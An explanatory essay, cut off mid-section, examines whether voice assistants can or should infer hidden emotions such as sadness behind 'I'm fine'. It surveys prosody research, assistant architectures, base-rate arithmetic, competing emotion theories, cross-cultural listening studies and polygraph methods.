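# Should conversational AI refuse to infer hidden emotions from a user's voice?

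## What does it mean to infer a hidden emotion from a voice?

Inferring emotion from a voice means using the way people speak to judge what they feel. Human listeners do this all the time. Speech emotion recognition software attempts it by assigning emotion labels or numerical scores to recorded speech. The subject has become more pressing because conversational AI systems now take in the sound of a user's voice as well as the words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in its announcement *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice conversation and dictation.

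A hidden emotion here is one the speaker has denied or has not put into words. Whether an assistant should refuse to infer such emotions depends on what it would claim and what would be done with the claim.

### Prosody and the design of voice assistants

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses and voice quality of speech, as distinct from the words. It helps listeners tell a question from a statement and a sincere remark from a sarcastic one. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much it adds. They trained one classifier on audio and another on text, then calculated how much each reduced uncertainty about a label, such as the emotion in a podcast clip. The audio carried more than ten times as much information about emotion and sarcasm as the text of a single sentence, but only 2.4 times as much about whether the sentence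 was a question. Text from a longer stretch of conversation might well narrow the gap. The emotion labels also came from listeners, so the result concerns how speakers came across, not what they felt.

An assistant's design determines whether information about how the user sounds reaches the part that writes the reply. In a chained system, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes an answer, and a third model reads it aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, still recommends this design to businesses that want to inspect the text at each stage. Only text passes between the models, so prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, points out.

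A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio without first converting the user's speech to text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described an early example, in which a single neural network processed all inputs and outputs. Some newer models are also "full-duplex", meaning they process incoming speech while talking.

The difference between the designs is less clear in practice. A developer can run a separate emotion classifier beside a chained system and pass its output to the language model as text. Hume AI, which sells voice models, suggested this in its *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, with the sample line "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated". A model that receives audio may also make little use of tone of voice. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared three small, older open speech models with chained systems built on the same language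 models. One speech model, Ultravox, gave nearly the same answers as its chained counterpart on a topic-sorting task, including the same mistakes. When Billa erased the traces of pitch and loudness inside Ultravox, its accuracy at labelling emotion in television dialogue fell by only 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for another model, Qwen2-Audio.

### Four statements about "I'm fine"

Suppose an assistant is helping a user rearrange a week of appointments and asks whether everything is all right. The user says "I'm fine" in a quiet, slow, flat voice. In a chained system, the language model receives only the two reassuring words. A speech-to-speech model also receives the way they were spoken, and could respond with any of four kinds of statement.

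| Kind of statement | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the sound | "You are speaking quietly." | The audio has that property |
| Impression | "You sound sad." | Listeners would describe the voice that way |
| Attribution | "You are sad." | The user feels sad |
| Concealment claim | "You are sad and hiding it." | The user feels sad, knows it, and wants the assistant to believe otherwise |

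A description of the sound comes closest to a plain measurement, but it still needs a standard of comparison. A voice can sound quiet just because the microphone is far away. "Slowly" may mean slower than most people or slower than this user on other days, and an assistant can judge the second only if it has earlier recordings of the same user. Current models can also get the sound itself wrong. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examined frustration detection on calls handled by a clinical voice agent, where patients often reply in a word or two. One such reply, "No.", was labeled "frustrated", but a model working from the audio judged it calm. The model explained that the speaker's single word, "Yeah", had a neutral to slightly agreeable tone, but its description of the tone is unreliable if it got the word wrong.

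To move from a description to an impression, the assistant needs evidence about how many people who heard the clip would call it sad. Hume AI's scores were impressions of this kind, according to the company's FAQ. They gave the likelihood that an average listener would use a given emotion word for the expression, and the company warned customers that they were "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". OpenAI trained GPT-4o to phrase its answers as impressions ("they sound like") when users asked about a speaker's accent.

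Listeners often disagree about which emotion they hear in a voice. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,902 Italian recordings in which 431 speakers acted one of six emotions or a neutral state. Five listeners judged each clip. A single listener's choice matched the requested emotion 66% of the time. The most popular of the five choices matched it 79% of the time, but only 67% for fear. All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips. These speakers were trying to convey an emotion, and someone who mutters "I'm fine" to hide one probably gives listeners fewer cues.

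Before an assistant concludes that a user with a quiet, slow, flat voice is sad, it needs evidence about that user, and in particular some reason to discount other causes such as tiredness, boredom with the question or illness. *Investigating emotions in Parkinson's disease*, a review, describes an experiment in which 16 patients and 16 healthy people of similar age and education spoke the name "Anna" in a happy, a sad and a neutral way. The patients used a smaller range of pitch and loudness. *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* reports that others see people with the disease as less happy and less friendly because of their speech and reduced facial movement, and that even carers often misread their feelings. "You sound sad" might accurately describe the impression such a speaker makes even when "you are sad" is false. Knowing how the user normally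 talks, what has happened that day and what the user says when asked would help the assistant tell the difference.

A user who is hiding sadness must be sad, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. An assistant that is 60% sure a user is sad can be at most 60% sure that the user is hiding it, and should usually be a good deal less sure, because it also needs evidence that the user intends to hide it. "I'm fine" may be a courtesy, or it may mean "I can manage" or "I would rather not discuss this with software", neither of which is a deception. Some people are sad without having noticed. An assistant that goes from inferring sadness to inferring concealment often has no new evidence. It treats the flat voice first as a sign of sadness and then, because the voice clashes with the words, as a sign that the user is hiding it.

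### Stating, acting and passing on

"Refusing to infer" can mean several things, because an assistant (or the company behind it) can decline to do any of the following:

- state the inference, for example by telling the user "you sound down";
- act on it, by softening its voice, shortening its answers, suggesting a break or changing what it offers;
- store it or pass it on, for instance by writing "low mood" into a record that the operator can read. The operator is the business that builds a product on an AI model and sets its instructions.

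A system can detect an emotion in a voice without stating it, and most people would notice only what it states. A user who asks "how do I sound?" and receives a polite refusal may conclude that the system has no view, but the refusal is evidence only about what the system will say. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the information inside a model can differ from what it reports. The researchers used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open audio models. At the best layer, the classifiers identified the style 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When three of the models were asked to describe the tone, they were right only 20 to 54% of the time, and none exceeded 30% for sad speech. The models failed to report information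 they carried, even though they were not refusing to answer. A model trained to decline the question could carry the same information.

A model can carry this information without acting on it, as Billa's results show. But in a speech-to-speech model, the network that takes in the flat "I'm fine" also produces the reply, and training it to avoid sentences such as "you are sad" does not directly stop it from adapting its words, pace or tone to the user's voice. Developers often want that adaptation. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) advertises a model that can speak "empathetically when a user is frustrated". Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a setting that makes the model try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. However, *Gemini Live API*, a guide from LiveKit, whose tools connect to Google's models,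 lists the setting as unsupported in Gemini 3.1. Testing whether an assistant acts on mood would require playing it the same words in different voices and comparing what it does.

A voice assistant can also pass information about a user's emotions to a third party without mentioning it to the user. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* describes an assistant that answers frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. It also sends the developer a transcript of each user message with measures of the user's vocal expression. Those measures are sent separately from the assistant's reply, so the developer could collect a record of the user's mood even if the assistant never mentioned it.

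A rule against any use of prosody would be too broad, because conversation depends on timing. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models follow pauses and changes in pace to decide whether to respond or keep listening. An assistant that waits because the user is speaking slowly is using prosody without inferring an emotion.

The strongest case for refusal is that a flat "I'm fine" has too many possible causes for an assistant to tell people what they feel, let alone that they are hiding it. People also cannot easily keep signs of emotion out of their voices. If the inference is wrong, it misrepresents them. If it is right, it takes information they chose not to share and may give it to a business with its own interests.

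One argument against refusing is that people convey meaning through their tone of voice and expect listeners to notice it. An assistant that considers only the words will answer someone in distress as though nothing were wrong, and will fail most often with people who find it hardest to say they need help. If the assistant asks, "You sound tired, would you like to leave this for tomorrow?" and is mistaken, it does little harm, and the user can correct it at once.

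### Measuring whether an inference is right

Researchers often score emotion on two scales rather than with a single word. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal (some papers say "activation") is how activated or calm the person is. Sadness and contentment can both be low in arousal, but they differ in valence. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that arousal shows mainly in the sound of speech and valence more in the words. So in the "I'm fine" example, the quiet, slow, flat delivery points to low arousal more clearly than to unhappiness.

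For a yes-or-no question such as "is this user sad?", four quantities describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

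positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

How often an emotion detector's flags are correct depends on how common the emotion is among its users. Among 1,000 users of whom 100 are sad, a hypothetical sadness detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 80 of the sad users and 180 of the other 900. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are actually sad, would be 80 out of 260, or 31%. If only 20 of the 1,000 were hiding sadness, an equally accurate concealment detector would flag 16 of them and 196 others, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be correct. If half the users were sad, as might happen on a crisis line, the sadness detector would be right about 80% of the people it flagged.

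All of these figures depend on ground truth, the independent fact used to check a test's results. An X-ray can usually provide it for a broken bone. For a feeling, it could come from the speaker's own report, an observer's label or the situation, and these can disagree.

El-Tawil and colleagues compared observers' labels for 273 unscripted monologues with the speakers' own ratings of their valence and arousal, made immediately afterwards. On their measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and around 0 is none, valence scored 0.30 and arousal −0.04, so observers' ratings of how activated a speaker was showed no agreement with the speaker's own. Agreement was much higher in a second collection, of acted conversations, at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. Those speakers had rated themselves after watching their recordings. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the higher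 agreement, and watching a recording does put speakers in nearly the same position as an observer.

The choice of ground truth can determine whether a system looks good. One speech model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on observers' labels scored 0.48 for arousal on the monologues when tested against observers' labels, but 0.03 against the speakers' own. A developer could publish the first score in good faith, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about what the speakers felt.

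Observers seem to miss some emotions more than others. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service interactions, participants and outsiders both labelled the emotions in the participants' messages. For fear, relief and admiration, more than 70% of the labels on average came from the participant alone.

Self-reports can be unreliable because people misremember, lack the right word or prefer not to say. The user's situation is not conclusive either. If the user has just cancelled a holiday, both sadness and relief become more likely, and theories of emotion differ over how closely feelings, circumstances and outward expression are related. It is even harder to check a claim that a user who says "I'm fine" is hiding an emotion, because the claim contradicts the user's own report. A researcher would need something like a confidential account from the same person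 later on. An assistant doesn't have that account during the conversation and can at most ask again.

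## Does each emotion have its own sound?

An assistant could detect sadness in a user who says "I'm fine" if sad people shared a way of speaking that nobody else used. Psychologists have looked for such patterns for decades, usually by recording actors and asking listeners to name the emotion. Listeners do better than chance, but researchers still cannot specify which sound goes with which emotion. Most of the evidence also comes from speakers who were trying to convey an emotion, while a user who says "I'm fine" may be trying to hide one.

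### What three theories of emotion predict

According to basic emotion theory, certain emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss, and each has a largely universal expression. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023), who compared the theory with a constructionist rival, report that its supporters agree on at least five such emotions, namely happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The strong form of the theory implies that the voice alone contains enough regularities to distinguish these emotions, and that listeners anywhere can tell them apart without sharing the speaker's language. Supporters of weaker versions allow for regional differences in expression, much like accents, but expect listeners from every culture to do better than chance. It would count against these versions if people from an isolated culture could not tell a frightened sound from an angry one,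 or if recordings of frightened people had no common pattern.

Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how people evaluate what happens to them: whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or blocks their goals, and whether they can cope with it. Klaus Scherer, a leading researcher on emotional voices, proposed that each evaluation changes the voice by changing breathing and muscle tension in the throat and mouth. An angry man who expects to win an argument should therefore sound different from one who feels helpless, although both would call the feeling anger. The theory would be weakened if researchers changed how much control speakers thought they had and the speakers' voices did not change in the predicted direction.

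Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell think the voice conveys valence and arousal, and that listeners infer the rest from the situation and the emotion concepts they have learned. On this view anger has no sound of its own, because angry people may shout, go quiet or laugh bitterly, depending on whom they are angry with and why. The strongest evidence against constructionism would be that listeners can distinguish two states with the same valence and arousal, such as anger and fear, even when they share no culture with the speaker, know nothing of the situation and have no list of emotions to choose from.

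All three theories predict much of the evidence, so that evidence does not help to choose between them. For example, anger involves higher arousal than sadness, so anyone who can hear arousal can tell a furious speaker from a grieving one.

### Speaker, sound and listener

*The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024), a review of the field, describes an influential framework that psychologists adapted from Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of perception. A speaker's emotional state affects measurable properties of the voice, such as pitch and loudness. A listener perceives those properties, though not exactly as an instrument would measure them, and uses them to judge the speaker's state. Some researchers study encoding, the link between the state and the sound, while others study decoding, the link between the sound and the judgment.

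Researchers can put a number on each link. If we leave aside anything that listeners pick up and the researchers did not measure, the standard equation is:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict the state) × (how well the cues predict the judgment) × (how closely listeners' weighting of the cues matches the true one)

The first two terms are correlations, and accuracy is the correlation between listeners' judgments and speakers' actual states. Suppose the cues predict sadness with a correlation of 0.4, listeners' judgments follow the cues with a correlation of 0.8, and listeners give each cue exactly the right weight. Their accuracy is then 0.32, and perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.4. Listeners can therefore agree closely about who sounds sad and still be poor at detecting actual sadness.

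Few studies measure the speaker's emotional state. *The expression of awe*, a recent review written from the perspective of basic emotion theory, describes the usual method. People, often trained actors, read nonsense syllables or neutral sentences in a given emotional tone, and listeners pick the best match from a list of emotion words. A correct answer shows that the listener identified the emotion the speaker was told to express.

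### The search for an acoustic signature

In an influential 1996 study, Rainer Banse and Scherer measured 29 acoustic features in actors' portrayals of 14 emotions. Different combinations of features predicted which emotion listeners would choose. But the descriptions of how each emotion sounds overlap a good deal. In Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues' summary of the results, a quiet voice is typical of sadness, anxiety, boredom and shame, and a high voice is typical of hot anger, panic, desperation and elation. A quiet, slow, flat "I'm fine" fits boredom ("low and quiet voice with slow speech rate") better than sadness ("quiet and thin voice").

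Later researchers measured more acoustic features, and one standard set now has 88. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues reviewed work published between 1996 and 2021, expecting to find a settled description of how each emotion sounds. They found so little consensus that they called the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotional state "illusory". One of the largest analyses they cite covered more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech from around the world. It found that the relation between acoustics and emotion varied from one collection of recordings to another, and that the speaker's country and language substantially affected it.

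Most of the findings are also relative. Speakers tend to use a lower pitch when performing sadness than when performing happiness, but Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues knew of no study that established how much lower a voice must be before it sounds sad.

Studies of happiness show how uneven the evidence is. *Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020) reviewed 108 studies of positive emotions in the voice. Compared with neutral speech, happy speech was fairly consistently louder and higher-pitched, with more variation in both. Nine studies found that happy speakers slowed down, while five found that they sped up. Some of the confusion probably comes from the labels, because the studies used 52 terms for positive states, and "happiness" and "joy" covered anything from contentment to exhilaration.

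#### Arousal and valence

Arousal has the clearest physical effect on the voice. Highly aroused speakers tend to be louder, higher-pitched and faster. In the studies that Kamiloğlu and colleagues compared, joy and amusement had higher pitch and loudness than pleasure and contentment, as their arousal would suggest, but arousal did not explain the differences in other acoustic features. Kamiloğlu and colleagues explain that the vocal folds set the basic pitch, while the throat and mouth filter the sound, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. Some research suggests that valence shows more in how this filter distributes energy across frequencies, but fewer studies of positive emotions have measured this.

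*The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect* reports three experiments in which a total of 90 listeners judged wordless sounds made by ten women who were not professional actors. The women expressed triumph, anger, fear, pain, positive surprise and sexual pleasure, at intensities from low to peak. Listeners could judge how intense and aroused the women sounded, and could classify moderate and strong emotions. At peak intensity, however, they had the most trouble telling which emotion was being expressed, or even whether it was pleasant.

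Arousal generally leaves clearer traces in the voice than valence does, and listeners pick them up. But a speaker can feel agitated and sound calm, so listeners don't necessarily know how activated the speaker feels, as the mismatch in El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues showed.

### The dispute over Himba listeners

If emotional sounds are universal, people with little exposure to Western culture should recognise them in Western voices. Disa Sauter, Frank Eisner, Paul Ekman and Sophie Scott tested this in 2010 with members of the Himba ethnic group in remote villages in north-western Namibia. Each participant heard a short story that named an emotion, such as one about someone who suddenly faces a dangerous animal and feels very scared. They then heard two wordless Western sounds, such as a scream and a sigh, and chose the one that fitted the story. Himba listeners chose the expected sound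 more often than they would have by guessing. Sauter and her colleagues took this as support for universal recognition, mainly of the basic emotions.

The choice between two sounds may have made the task too easy. A listener could match a scream, rather than a sigh, to a frightening story just because the scream is unpleasant, without recognising fear. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) therefore ran two further experiments with Himba listeners, reported in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*. In the first, 24 Himba adults and 24 people at a Boston museum each heard 18 sounds that English speakers had made to portray nine emotions, and described the emotion in their own words instead of choosing from options.

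Himba listeners described laughter as amusement, or something close to it, 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the Americans. The Himba listeners often described screams as fear, but they used "fear" for so many other sounds that their accuracy was no better than chance. For the remaining seven emotions, including anger and sadness, fewer than 5% of their answers matched the intended emotion. They did better on broader properties, giving a word with the right valence for 50% of the sounds and the right arousal for 37%, compared with 75% and 73% for the Americans.

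Some of the gap may reflect how Himba people talk about others. On 69% of trials they named an action or situation, such as "scream", rather than a feeling. The Americans did so on 12%. But when the experimenters prompted them for a feeling, Himba listeners usually gave one. Their final answers included a mental state on 71% of trials, not far below the Americans' 83%, so this habit can't account for the whole difference.

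In the second experiment, Gendron and colleagues gave 37 other Himba listeners the story task and varied the wrong sound that was paired with the right one. When the two sounds matched in arousal but not valence, such as a triumphant "woohoo" and an angry growl, listeners chose correctly 61% of the time (chance was 50%). They did no better than chance when the sounds matched in valence only, or in both valence and arousal, as anger and fear do.

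This is close to what constructionists predict, except that listeners also failed when the wrong sound differed from the right one in both valence and arousal. That should have been the easiest comparison for anyone who could hear valence. Each person had only four or five trials of each kind, and the best score was 61%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise specific emotions. Sauter and her colleagues replied in 2015 that Himba listeners in their study had beaten chance even when both sounds had the same valence. Gendron's group answered that, in that study, the experimenters had checked that participants could explain the emotion in each story, which may have taught them what to listen for.

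The dispute leaves laughter as the clearest case of a sound that people in both cultures interpret alike. It also shows how much the form of the question affects the score. Even the American listeners matched the intended emotion less often in their own words than people had in earlier studies that supplied stories or labels. But people don't always mention everything they perceive. Alan Cowen (2019) points out in his dissertation, *Mapping the passions*, that someone who describes a green apple as "a fruit" can still see that it is green. Lists of labels probably overstate what the voice alone conveys, while free description understates it.

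Smaller cultural differences also affect how accurately people recognise emotion. Scherer and colleagues played recordings of German actors to listeners from Germany and eight other cultures. Accuracy fell with distance from Germany and was higher among people whose language was closer to German. In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined studies of faces, bodies and voices. People recognised emotions across cultures at rates above chance, but were more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which suggests that people partly learn how others express emotion.

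### How many emotions can listeners hear?

Cowen and his colleagues think that both sides of this dispute have worked with too few emotions. In *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization*, Cowen, Elfenbein and colleagues (2018) had 1,105 English speakers in the United States judge "vocal bursts", which are short wordless sounds such as gasps and groans. They used 2,032 bursts recorded in the laboratory and 48 from real life. They concluded that vocal bursts convey at least 24 kinds of emotion, and that categories such as awe and sympathy explained listeners' judgments better than ratings of qualities such as valence and arousal did. The categories blended gradually into one another.

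The study describes in detail how listeners interpret vocal bursts, which the lens model calls decoding. Listeners can agree that a gasp sounds like awe whether or not the person who gasped felt any, and the 24 categories don't show how often the emotion people hear matches the one the speaker felt. Speech seems to convey somewhat less than bursts. In related research on 2,519 speech samples by 100 actors from five cultures, Cowen and other colleagues found 12 kinds of emotion that listeners in the United States and India could distinguish.

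The number of categories also depends on the method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) presents a case study of Cowen and Dacher Keltner's similar research on the feelings that short videos evoke. Cowen and Keltner began with 34 emotion categories, searched for videos to fit them, asked viewers to choose among the categories and then applied a new statistical technique to the answers. Barrett and colleagues have suggested that this technique favours the categories the researchers started with.

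People who sort sounds in a different way find fewer groups. In *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, speakers of English, Swedish and Russian classified 132 sounds that people had made outside the laboratory. The clearest types in all three languages were laughing, crying, screaming and moaning. Apart from laughing and crying, the sounds fell roughly along a single scale of pitch. But each of these types of sound can accompany several emotions, since people scream on roller coasters as well as in danger.

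Cowen later founded Hume AI, whose emotion scores appeared earlier as an example of impressions. The company's website lists a paper by Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Cowen that sets out the theory behind this research. They hold that people feel and express blends of twenty or more kinds of emotion. They reject both the sharp boundaries of basic emotion theory and the constructionist view that valence and arousal come first and concepts then shape them into specific emotions. The theory explains well why "you sound sad" is often too crude a description.

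### Acted and real speech

Of the 108 studies that Kamiloğlu and colleagues reviewed, 84 used acted expressions and only 14 used spontaneous ones. Listeners recognised positive emotions 60% of the time on average in speech and 71.7% of the time in nonverbal sounds such as laughs and sighs. The difference makes sense, because people don't have to shape the mouth and tongue to form words when they laugh or sigh. An assistant mostly hears speech, so the 60% figure is the relevant one, although it comes largely from acted recordings.

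Constructionists regard the reliance on actors as a serious gap. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions*, which applies the constructionist account to music, finds "little and conflicting evidence" that the patterns predicted by basic emotion theorists appear in spontaneous expressions. But researchers have collected little spontaneous vocal data, as the paper acknowledges, so failing to find the patterns is weak evidence that they don't exist.

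Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, made one of the more direct comparisons between real and acted emotional speech. They took 80 clips from German radio interviews in which people talked about highly charged events, such as the death of their child or a lottery win. The clips lasted about two seconds on average, and the researchers removed wording that gave the emotion away. Actors then recorded the same passages. They knew the text, the situation and the emotion, but never heard the original.

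The researchers played the acted and real clips to 120 listeners, 40 each in Germany, Romania and Indonesia, who chose between anger, fear, joy and sadness. Listeners were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 43% on the acted clips and 39% on the real ones. They recognised anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was real. Their accuracy on fear was close to chance for both types of clip.

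If insincerity were the main reason for high scores in other studies, these actors should have been much easier to read than the radio speakers, but the gap was small. The selection of clips probably matters as much as whether the speech is acted. Jürgens and colleagues did not choose the most recognisable performances, and they took each short clip from a longer passage that the actor spoke. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues note that in many other studies, researchers first play the recordings to a panel and discard those that the panel finds hard to recognise. The remaining clips are more stereotyped and vary less, so listeners score higher and the acoustic patterns look more regular than they are in ordinary speech.

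The three groups of listeners also made different mistakes. With the real clips, German listeners tended to answer "anger", while Romanian and Indonesian listeners tended to answer "sadness" and avoid "anger". German listeners were somewhat more accurate overall, as the in-group advantage would predict. The same voice can therefore give different impressions in different countries, so telling someone "you sound angry" is incomplete without specifying which listeners would hear anger.

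Listeners distinguished real speech from acting only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to assume that speech was genuine, so they accepted about half of the acted clips as real. A voice that sounds sincerely sad is therefore only slight evidence that the sadness is sincere. The "real" emotions in this study were also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from what the speakers said and the situation they described, without asking the speakers.

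#### Intensity

Patrik Juslin, Petri Laukka and Tanja Bänziger compared acted and spontaneous speech more broadly in 2018, using recordings from 23 sources. According to Kamiloğlu and colleagues, most acoustic features followed similar patterns in both, with some subtle differences. For instance, happy speech varied more in pitch when acted. Juslin and his colleagues also found that spontaneous speech of high emotional intensity conveyed specific emotions to listeners about as well as posed speech had in earlier research. Basic emotion theorists can use this finding to argue that weak results with everyday recordings reflect weak emotions.

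Greater intensity does not always help listeners identify an emotion. *Loud and unclear* (Atias, Todorov and colleagues, 2019) used sounds people made in highly emotional real situations, including joyful reunions and frightening encounters. Listeners confused the positive sounds with the negative ones, and the confusion grew with intensity. They also rated the vocal reactions of real lottery winners as more negative when the prize was larger. Seeing the situation resolved the ambiguity, and the same sound could seem positive in one visual context and negative in another.

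Atias and colleagues contrast two explanations of what such sounds are for. Most emotion theorists assume that a vocalisation expresses a feeling, while researchers who draw on studies of animal communication see it as a flexible way to influence others. A scream gets attention, and people nearby can usually see whether its cause is good or bad. The lottery results fit this second view well, though they concern wordless sounds made in extreme moments.

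The findings of Juslin's team and Atias's team are compatible if recognition improves as emotions become stronger and then falls at the extreme. *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity* found that recognition peaked in the middle of the range. Someone rearranging appointments with an assistant is probably near the mild end, where feelings affect the voice least and habits, accent, health and the microphone have relatively more effect.

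### What research on faces adds

The most thorough review of whether expressions reveal feelings is about faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and three colleagues with differing views of emotion reviewed the evidence that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and so on. Two of their tests, reliability and specificity, are especially useful here. Reliability, which corresponds to sensitivity, is how often people in a given emotional state make the expression.

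Faces did not do well on either test. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they do something else, and they also scowl when they are not angry, such as when concentrating. The reviewers concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl alone.

The results for faces do not transfer directly to voices. Arousal affects breathing and the tension of the vocal folds, so the voice might reveal things that the face does not, and holding a smile may be easier than steadying a shaking voice. But a claim about the voice has to pass the same two tests. Suppose that half of all sad users speak quietly and slowly, and that one in five of the others do too. If 10% of users are sad, a quiet, slow voice raises the probability that a user is sad from 10% to 22%, which is still far too low to justify saying "you are sad".

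Recognition studies cannot provide the figures for such a calculation. They measure how listeners sort recordings made to express particular emotions, usually with equal numbers for each emotion. They do not show how many sad people go through a day without sounding sad, or how many people with quiet voices are just tired.

Cowen, Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner replied to the review in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions*. In his dissertation, which develops the same argument, Cowen argues that the critics tested too simple a theory, in which there are six emotions, each with one facial expression and a standard cause. An insult may leave one person angry, another embarrassed and a third contemptuous, so the absence of a scowl does not show that expressions fail to match feelings. The same emotion can also appear in the voice or posture, or blended with another emotion. Cowen estimates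 that neither the six basic emotions nor valence and arousal can account for more than 30% of the variation in the experiences that people reliably report and the expressions that they reliably recognise.

This is a reasonable defence of the idea that expressions carry information, but it gives less support to reading a feeling from a single cue. If an event can produce many emotions and each emotion has many expressions, interpreting one flat "I'm fine" requires more knowledge of the person and the situation than the older theory implied. Cowen himself looks to large statistical models, and to expressions combined with context, to establish how much expressions can reveal.

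A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded the faces of people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average experience that viewers reported "with remarkable accuracy". Individual expressions varied a great deal, partly because people felt different things about the same video. Averaging over many viewers cancels out personal habits and passing distractions, so it is a sound way to learn how an audience feels about a film. But an assistant usually has to judge one user from one remark, and cannot average those differences away.

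### What "I'm fine" allows a listener to claim

Describing how a voice sounds, as in "you are speaking quietly", does not require a theory of emotion. Researchers have standard tools for measuring pitch, loudness and tempo.

Impressions of how a voice sounds have the most support from research on emotion. Listeners within a culture share many of these impressions, and they agree best about arousal and strong signals such as laughter. "You sound low in energy" is therefore safer than "you sound sad", since four different emotions in Banse and Scherer's data might lead a listener to say the latter. An assistant with users in many countries should not assume that they all hear a voice the same way, or as the people who labelled its training data did.

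The evidence for attributions is much weaker. A user's voice can change the odds that they are sad, perhaps considerably if they are sobbing, and all three theories allow for that. But none of the studies shows that ordinary speech identifies a specific feeling in a particular person, and the radio recordings suggest that two seconds of speech is often not enough to do so, even when the speech is highly emotional. The flat voice alone is at most a reason to ask the user how they feel.

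Research on emotional expression does not support an assistant's claim that a user is sad and hiding it, because the speakers studied were either performing emotions or talking openly about events that had moved them. Gendron and colleagues even consider the absence of masking an advantage of posed sounds, since masking makes the cues less regular. To justify the claim, an assistant would need evidence that the effort of hiding a feeling has its own effect on the voice.

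## Can a voice show that someone is lying?

A user who hides sadness behind "I'm fine" is mildly deceiving the listener, so research on lie detection is relevant to whether an assistant could hear the concealment. Unlike emotion researchers, lie researchers can often check an answer against a fact, such as the result of a drug test. But they have not found any sign in the body or the voice that appears only when people lie. Most of the signs they have found are signs of stress, which truthful people also feel.

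Researchers have studied the polygraph, which records bodily responses to questions, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, more than any other lie-detection method. It does not analyse the voice, but voice-based lie detectors rely on the same assumption, that lying causes stress and an instrument can measure its effects.

### How a polygraph examiner looks for a lie

People's bodies react so differently that a racing heart reveals little by itself. Examiners therefore compare one person's responses to different questions. They most often use the comparison question test, one of several formats that the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes. In a burglary case, it would go roughly like this:

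1. The examiner talks to the suspect for half an hour to two hours or more, explaining the test and discussing the case.
2. In some versions, the suspect then picks a playing card and, while connected to the machine, denies having picked each card in turn. The main purpose is to convince the suspect that the machine can recognise a lie.
3. The examiner asks a series of questions while the machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure. "Relevant" questions concern the crime, such as "Did you break into the house?" "Comparison" questions concern general misconduct, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" The examiner steers the suspect towards answering "no" to these, although most people who do so are lying.
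4. The examiner compares the responses to the two types of question, often giving each comparison a score from +3 to −3. The total determines whether the result is "deceptive", "truthful" or "inconclusive".

In theory, an innocent suspect reacts most to the comparison questions, because he lies when answering them, while a burglar reacts most to questions about the burglary. But an innocent suspect who is afraid that nobody will believe him may react to the burglary questions just as a burglar would, because he knows his answers to them could send him to prison.

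The concealed information test avoids part of this problem. In a burglary case, the examiner lists several ways into the house, only one of which the burglar used. An innocent suspect has no reason to react to that one more than to the others. The method works only if investigators know a detail that an innocent person does not. It has no obvious equivalent for emotions, because an assistant that suspects a user of hiding sadness has no independently known fact to test the user with.

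### What the 2003 review concluded

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the polygraph while federal agencies were using it to screen their own staff for security risks. Its committee estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies.

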